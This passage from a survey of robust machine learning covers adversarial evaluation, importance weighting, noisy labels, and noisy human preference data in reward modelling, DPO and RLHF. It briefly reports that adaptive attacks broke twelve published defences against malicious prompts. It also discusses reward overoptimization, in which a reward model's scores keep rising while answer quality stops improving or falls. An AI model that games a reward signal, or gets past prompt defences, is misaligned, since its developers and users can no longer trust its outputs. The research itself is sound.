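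The margin is clearly a better basis for weighting examples than the step count, but the evidence that reweighting helps is weaker. MAIL lowered the AutoAttack score by more than a point when added to standard adversarial training. When added to TRADES, it raised the score by half a point but lowered accuracy on clean images by more than two points. On a smaller network, the gain over TRADES was 2.5 points.

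Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks. They also ran AutoAttack on a version that trained on 500,000 extra images and used both CW and PGD attacks. This version scored 59.64%, and the method it modified scored 59.53%.

As of 2026, AutoAttack is still the usual minimum test for image classifiers and the standard test on the public RobustBench leaderboard. Careful evaluators also design adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence, because a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that a new defence introduces. This practice has spread to language models. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences against malicious prompts. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

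### Importance weighting

Distribution shift need not involve an attacker. If one knows how the training data and the data in use differ, importance weighting corrects for it. The derivation takes one line, in which p_train and p_use are the probabilities of an example in training and in use:

E_use[ℓ] = Σ p_use · ℓ = Σ p_train · (p_use / p_train) · ℓ = E_train[w · ℓ], with w = p_use / p_train

For example, suppose that 80% of a camera's training images show daytime and 20% show night, but in use the split is even. The network's average loss is 0.1 by day and 0.6 at night. The training average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, which is too optimistic. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for day and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for night, and the weighted average is

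0.8 × 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 0.35

which is exactly the average loss in use. The method fails if the training set contains no night images at all, since no weight can make up for missing examples.

### When the shift is unknown

Distributionally robust training is meant for cases where the distribution of future data is unknown. It minimizes the loss under the worst distribution within some distance of the training distribution. In a common form, an imaginary adversary assigns a weight to each training example. The weights must average 1, and a limit δ restricts how far they may depart from 1.

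Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, published at ICML 2018) that, for classification, training against an adversary that reweights the data often gives the same classifier as ordinary training. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The adversary moves weight from correct answers to errors, and since all errors have the same loss, the worst-case error rate depends only on the number of errors. If the reweighting is limited to a Pearson divergence of δ = 0.5, a classifier with a 10% error rate has a worst-case rate of about 31%, and one with 20% has about 48%. The classifier with fewer ordinary errors also has fewer worst-case errors, so both criteria choose the same one.

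In practice, networks are trained with smooth losses such as the negative logarithm. Hu and colleagues showed that with such losses, unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, worst-case training can still return the classifier that is best for the *training* distribution. For a binary classifier with limited data, any solution of worst-case training also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. This makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers and gives mislabeled examples some of the greatest weight in training.

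The underlying problem is that the adversary may reweight every example independently. The paper proposed the extra assumption that the data fall into groups and that only the proportions of the groups change, not their contents. The user supplies the groups, for instance by class or collection site.

This changes which classifier training selects. Suppose that one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%. Classifier A has error rates of 2% and 40% on them, and classifier B has 8% on both. Ordinary training selects A, which has the lower overall error rate, at 5.8%. An adversary with δ = 0.5 can raise the smaller group's share to about 31%, which increases A's error rate to 13.9% and leaves B's at 8%.

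Hu and colleagues tested the idea with linear models. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income from census records, ordinary training had an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst change in class proportions. The usual worst-case method did no better, at 15.4% and 30.4%. The grouped version had error rates of 18.7% and 19.1%, so it was less accurate on ordinary data but much more stable. The test used the same groups and δ as the training, so it provides little evidence about shifts that the user did not anticipate.

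### Do the weights matter in deep networks?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, raised the more basic objection that importance weighting may have little effect on deep networks. Weights matter when a model has to make some errors, because they determine which errors are penalized most. A deep network can usually fit every training example, which leaves no training errors for the weights to trade off. Earlier theory had shown that, for linear models on separable data, long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the points lie, not on their weights.

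In one experiment, networks learned to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights between the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The class weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had little effect on the share of test images classified as dogs. Weighting also failed to correct for a training set with too few images of one class, although removing images from the larger class did change the predictions. L2 regularization, which penalizes large network parameters, restored part of the class weights' effect. So did batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, but dropout, which randomly switches units off, did not.

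The effect of importance weights can take a long time to fade. A language model that developers typically fine-tune for three or four epochs needed over 100 before its predictions settled, so the weights may still matter in ordinary use. But their effect then depends on when training stops, which has no principled connection to the shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and found the same pattern. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) provides part of the theory by showing that on separable data the weights affect how fast a linear model converges.

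### Dynamic importance weighting

In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) focused on a different problem, how to obtain good importance weights for complex data. Comparing two sets of raw images pixel by pixel does not work, so a trained network is needed to extract useful features. But training that network properly requires the weights, because without them its features reflect the wrong distribution.

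Their answer, dynamic importance weighting, is to improve both together. It requires a small sample of correctly labelled data from the target distribution. After an initial epoch without weights, the method does the following for each batch:

1. It computes the current network's losses on a batch of training examples and on a batch from the target sample.
2. It chooses non-negative weights, averaging about 1, that make the weighted training losses resemble the target losses as a whole distribution.
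3. It holds these weights fixed and updates the network on the weighted loss.

If four training examples have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 3 and 3, and the losses in the target batch are all close to 0.2, the best weights are about 2, 2, 0 and 0. The losses will have changed by the next update, so the method estimates the weights again.

The method treats label noise as another kind of distribution shift. Under 45% pair noise, a clear photograph of a cat is labeled "cat" 55% of the time in training and always in the target data, so the correct weight for that label is 1/0.55, or about 1.82. The label "lynx" appears 45% of the time in training and never in the target data, so its correct weight is 0/0.45, or zero. The result resembles small-loss selection, but the method uses clean examples to judge which losses suggest a wrong label, so the user doesn't need to know the noise rate.

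Fang and colleagues used 1,000 clean examples and compared weights from raw images, weights that they estimated once from the losses of a pretrained network, and weights that they re-estimated in every batch:

| Dataset and noise | From raw images | Estimated once | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30% pair | 45.02% | 80.45% | 84.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 42.84% | 71.47% | 76.26% |
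| CIFAR-100, 30% pair | 10.85% | 45.43% | 53.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 10.58% | 41.74% | 49.13% |

Most of the improvement came from using the network's losses, and re-estimation added another four to nine points. The experiments did not include co-teaching.

How well this answers Byrd and Lipton's objection depends on the kind of shift. In another experiment, on clothing images, each common class had 200 times as many training images as each rare one. Training without weights reached 79.12% accuracy, the exact weights 80.22% and dynamic weights 81.37%. When the ratio was 100, the exact weights did no better than training without weights. The exact weights therefore hardly helped, much as Byrd and Lipton would predict. Their objection is weaker for noisy labels. A network will eventually fit an example with a small positive weight, but the right weight for a mislabelled example can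 be zero, which removes it from the loss.

Dynamic weighting is also slow because it fully solves an optimization problem for every batch, usually on the main processor while the network trains on a graphics processor. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026), Fang, Lu and colleagues replaced this with a few small updates, typically one, that start from each example's previous weight and run entirely on the graphics processor. They report similar or better accuracy in much less training time. The new version also lets users choose among several ways of comparing the two distributions, but it still needs a small, correctly labelled sample from the target data.

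## From image classifiers to human preference data, 2023 to 2026

Han's joint project with AIP on trustworthy machine learning aims to extend the work on faulty labels, faulty inputs and shifted data to foundation models. People comparing a chatbot's answers sometimes choose the worse one, which produces a faulty label. The worked examples in a prompt may contain bad reasoning, which makes the input faulty. The data shifts during training because the model's answers change until they no longer resemble the ones people judged.

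### Human comparisons as labels

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers have annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model is a network that learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If a scores two points more than b, annotators should pick it 88% of the time.

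Training minimizes −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), the logistic loss of ordinary two-class classification. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the annotator picked a and 2.13 if the annotator picked b. The input is a pair of answers and the label records which one won, so a careless annotator produces noisy labels, just as one labeling photographs does.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. It subtracts from the score a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It treats β · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) as the reward of answer a, where π is the model in training and π_ref the starting model, and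 minimizes the same loss. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely has a reward of 0.30. In DPO, a flipped comparison therefore directly trains the model to make the worse answer more likely.

Estimates of how many comparisons are wrong vary widely between datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error detector on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in Anthropic's HH dataset and 47.8% in SHP. The detector probably counts some genuine differences of taste as errors, since it flags labels that a model scores as implausible, and a true noise rate of 48% would leave almost nothing to learn.

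### Why symmetric losses resist random flips

A symmetric loss is one for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant, K. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z), is an example with K = 1. Let z be the score in favour of the true label, which for a comparison is the reward of the better answer minus that of the worse one. If annotators flip a random fraction ε of the labels, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z) = (1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · (K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + εK

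Averaging over all comparisons gives the same relation for the risk, the average loss with unlimited data:

noisy risk = (1 − 2ε) × clean risk + εK

As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the reward model with the lower clean risk also has the lower noisy risk. Suppose model A has a clean risk of 0.20 and model B 0.30. At ε = 40%, their noisy risks are 0.44 and 0.46, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. Because the random error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size, it takes roughly 25 times as many comparisons to tell the two models apart. A symmetric loss removes the bias from random flips, but the extra comparisons are still needed.

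For the logistic loss, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) varies with z, from 1.39 at z = 0 to 5.01 at z = 5. Flipped labels therefore add a penalty that grows with the model's confidence and can change which of two models looks better. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the logistic loss would still rank the answers correctly, because the true label remains in the majority. A symmetric loss has the advantage of keeping *any* two models in the right order, which matters when the best available model is imperfect.

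When the model's prediction strongly contradicts a label, at z = −5, the logistic loss has a slope of 0.993 and the sigmoid loss has a slope of 0.007. Labels that contradict a confident prediction therefore have almost no effect on training with the sigmoid loss, which makes it similar to a gradual form of small-loss selection. But a model that is confidently wrong also learns little from correct labels.

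Earlier researchers had established the result for random flips. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, worked with a more general kind of noise, in which the two classes can have different error rates. Let π be the share of true positives among the examples labelled positive, and π′ their share among those labelled negative. For the balanced error rate, which counts both classes equally, the relation is

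noisy risk = (π − π′) × clean risk + K · (1 − π + π′)/2

Setting π = 1 − ε and π′ = ε gives the earlier formula. Using it does not require knowing π or π′. According to a later overview, *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues had already proved this case. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved the same relation for AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The AUC loss depends on the difference between two scores, as does the loss for a reward model.

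Any symmetric loss that never goes below zero is non-convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution. Symmetric losses also recover only the order of the answers, not the probability that an annotator would prefer one to the other.

### SymPO

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric one and called the method Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO). They tried to extend the guarantee to one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3 regardless of quality.

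Suppose GPT-4's answer comes first in 100 pairs and is better in 80 of them. The annotator labels those 80 correctly but gets 8 of the other 20 wrong, so the error rate is 0% when the first answer is better and 40% when the second is. Swapping the two answers, and the label with them, in a random half of the pairs makes the first answer better in about 50 pairs and the second better in the other 50. Each group has 4 wrong labels, so both error rates are 8%. The swap doesn't affect training, because r(a) − r(b) and the label change sign together, which leaves the loss unchanged. Nishimori and colleagues concluded that one-sided noise is equivalent to symmetric noise at the average rate.

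The swap evens out the error rates, but all eight wrong labels stay in the 20 pairs in which GPT-3 wrote the better answer. With a symmetric loss, those pairs count for only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 times as much as the others. The equivalence is exact if the answers appear in random order and annotators favour whichever comes first, because every pair then has the same chance of an error. It fits that kind of position bias better than favouritism towards one model.

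The second part of the theory explains why the right order of answers is enough. RLHF's ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose three answers are equally likely and have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, for an average of 1. Learned rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.7 preserve the order of the answers but not the gaps between them. With β = 1, the new probabilities are about 24%, 27% and 49%, and the average true reward rises to 1.25. Any reward that preserves the true ranking shifts probability towards better answers, although the theorem does not quantify the shift.

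For the experiments, Nishimori and colleagues used Llama-3.2 3B, a small language model, with 20,000 training comparisons from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. They flipped up to 40% of the comparisons at random. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers on 1,024 prompts. The win rates were:

| Method | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
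|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| SymPO, ramp loss | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid version beat DPO by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback and 2.5 on HH. More than half of that lead was already present with the original labels, perhaps because the original data is noisy or because the loss has some other advantage. rDPO, which corrects the loss for a known noise rate, did no better than DPO even though it used the true rate. ROPO, whose loss mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses, came closest to the sigmoid version and was statistically tied with it on HH. The comparison left out ROPO's filtering of noisy examples.

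DPO lost only about five points. If 39% of the HH labels were already wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random would have raised the noise rate to about 48%, and DPO should have learned almost nothing. Much of the win rate may come from the earlier supervised training on the preferred answers. The gap between losses was wider in a synthetic test, where the reward model had to learn which of two handwritten digits was larger. At 40% noise, accuracy was 58.3% with the logistic loss and 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. That model trained for 100 epochs, whereas the language model trained on each comparison only once during preference training, so it had less opportunity to memorize errors.

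The guarantees hold only with unlimited data, and they assume that the chance of an error does not depend on the pair of answers. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that annotators are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are similar. Their language-model tests used only random flips, so they did not cover such similarity-dependent errors or one-sided noise.

### Preference noise at scale

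Several groups outside AIP have examined how much harm wrong comparisons do. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed DPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps, as in practice. They assumed that the model's internal representations form two clusters, one for each preferred response. If the clusters are well separated, the error on new examples stays near zero up to a noise rate of ½ minus a margin that shrinks roughly as √(ln N/N) for N comparisons. Random noise is mainly a problem when the clusters overlap, making good and bad answers hard to tell apart, because the same accuracy then requires far more data.

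Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models based on Llama-3.1 8B on comparisons with seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some of the grades with random ones and measured accuracy on two standard benchmarks:

| Grades replaced | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
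| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The paper describes performance with 25% of the grades replaced as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. Replacing a quarter of the grades reverses only about 11% of the preferences, and replacing half reverses about 21%, because only three of the seven grades point in the wrong direction. When annotators were off by a single grade, accuracy hardly changed, even when every label was affected.

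The largest of these studies, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human annotators, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The improvement in answers grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, as long as the language model could move far enough from its starting point. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

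Aouad and colleagues then drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The same formula still fit the results, but less closely. For the smallest reward model, it explained 95.1% of the variation instead of 99.2%. The researchers suspect that this noise takes more data to average out. Bradley–Terry noise falls mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong answer does little harm, so the result is less informative about annotators who consistently misjudge certain kinds of answers.

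### Choosing which comparisons to keep

Pan and colleagues also tested co-teaching on preference data, along with more than a dozen other methods for noisy labels. They gave each answer a good or bad label based on its rating, flipped some of the training labels, and trained a small network on features from an existing reward model. These are the mean squared errors on clean test data:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
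|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| Robust DivideMix | 0.067 | 0.109 | 0.067 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Co-teaching did slightly better than standard training and much worse than a descendant of DivideMix. The later image experiments gave similar results. The test used labels for single answers, so it does not show how co-teaching would do on pairs of answers.

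SelectiveRM, the paper's new method, compares each label with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning. It leaves out a set fraction of the examples, those whose labels fit worst. The best fraction to leave out was close to the noise rate, so the method needs an estimate of that rate, much as co-teaching does. The language models trained with the improved reward models gained less than the reward models themselves. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.745 on HarmBench, a safety test, with SelectiveRM, up from 0.727 with standard reward training.

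Zhang, Wang and colleagues, including Han and Sugiyama, took a different approach to selection in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). They estimated the influence of each comparison, meaning how much a training step on it would reduce the loss on a validation set. They then split 5,000 UltraFeedback comparisons into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third separately. The middle third worked best. The lowest third made the model worse at telling good answers from bad ones, while the highest third helped at first, but then the model overfitted to a small number of pairs.

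Unlike small-loss selection, keeping the middle range of influence removes many of the easiest comparisons as well as the hardest, because comparisons that the model already fits well tend to have high influence. Zhang and colleagues also found that the same comparison can help one model and harm another. If so, cleaning a preference dataset once won't work for every model, and checking whether each label is right is not enough.

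Calculating the influences took about 10 hours for a model with one billion parameters, so the paper substitutes two faster scores, which took five minutes. One is the model's reward margin between the two answers. The other is the difference between the model's loss and that of a second model trained on the validation data. Selecting with both scores raised the average win rate by 13.58% over training on the full dataset, while using 50% to 64% of the comparisons. The method still needs a validation set with reasonably good labels.

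### When the reward model goes stale

Even a reward model trained on perfect comparisons can become unreliable, because annotators judged answers that the language model produced before RLHF. RLHF changes the answers, so the reward model must then score text unlike its training data. Its scores can keep rising while the quality of the answers stops improving or falls, a problem known as overoptimization.

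Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treated this as distribution shift and applied importance weighting. The weight of a comparison between answers a and b is

w = [π_now(a) · π_now(b)] / [π_start(a) · π_start(b)]

where π_now and π_start are the probabilities of an answer under the current and starting language models. The prompts and the annotators' preferences do not change, so they cancel out. If the current model is three times as likely to write a and half as likely to write b, the weight is 1.5. The method then works as follows:

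1. Train the language model against the current reward model, for 100,000 samples in the experiments.
2. Recalculate the weights of the original comparisons.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with the new weights.
4. Make the current language model the new reference for the KL penalty, and repeat.

No one has to label any new answers. The experiments covered summaries of online posts and a chatbot task, and a larger reward model supplied both the training labels and the final judgements. These are the win rates against reference answers, with three rounds of training for the new method:

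| Task and model | DPO | Standard RLHF | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains over standard RLHF were large for summaries and about three points for chat. Only the first row averages several runs. In another summarization test, which used GPT-4.1 nano as both annotator and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

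It is less clear that importance weighting produced these gains. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, so the raw weights can be extremely large or small. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. As a result, most comparisons had nearly equal weight when the reward model was retrained.

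In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference for the KL penalty gave 67.5%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from letting the language model move further from its starting point. Retraining the reward model accounts for the remaining four points, but no version was retrained with equal weights, so the effect of the weights can't be separated from that of retraining. The theory also assumes that the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly. If the model were very flexible, Byrd and Lipton's objection that importance weights have little lasting effect would apply here too.

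### Bad reasoning in the prompt

Han's group has also studied errors in prompts. A user can show a language model a few solved problems, with the reasoning written out, before asking a new question. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) introduced NoRa, a benchmark for testing how well models answer when that reasoning contains mistakes. It has 26,391 questions in mathematics, symbolic reasoning and common sense.

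The questions and final answers in the solved problems are correct, but some of the steps between them are irrelevant or false. A demonstration of addition in base 9, for example, might include a true but useless remark about base 10, or the false claim that base 9 has a digit 9. Like a noisy label, such a step gives the model a bad example to learn from. But the model's weights do not change, so methods that select training examples or correct the loss cannot help.

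The group's remedy is contrastive denoising, which gives the model noisy reasoning alongside a small amount of clean reasoning so that it can distinguish the two. The abstract of Han's 2025 talk on the method at the University of Technology Sydney reports a marked improvement. Like dynamic importance weighting for image classifiers, the method needs some trusted examples.

The same talk covered CounterAnimal, a dataset that tests whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, relies on misleading cues. Larger models and better data reduced the problem, but more data alone did not. The talk also covered unlearning, which removes unwanted behaviour from a trained model. Han's list of papers includes two from 2025 on unlearning in language models. Its 2026 papers include the work on valuable preference data, another on unlearning, and one on adapting image-text models to new data while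 they are in use.
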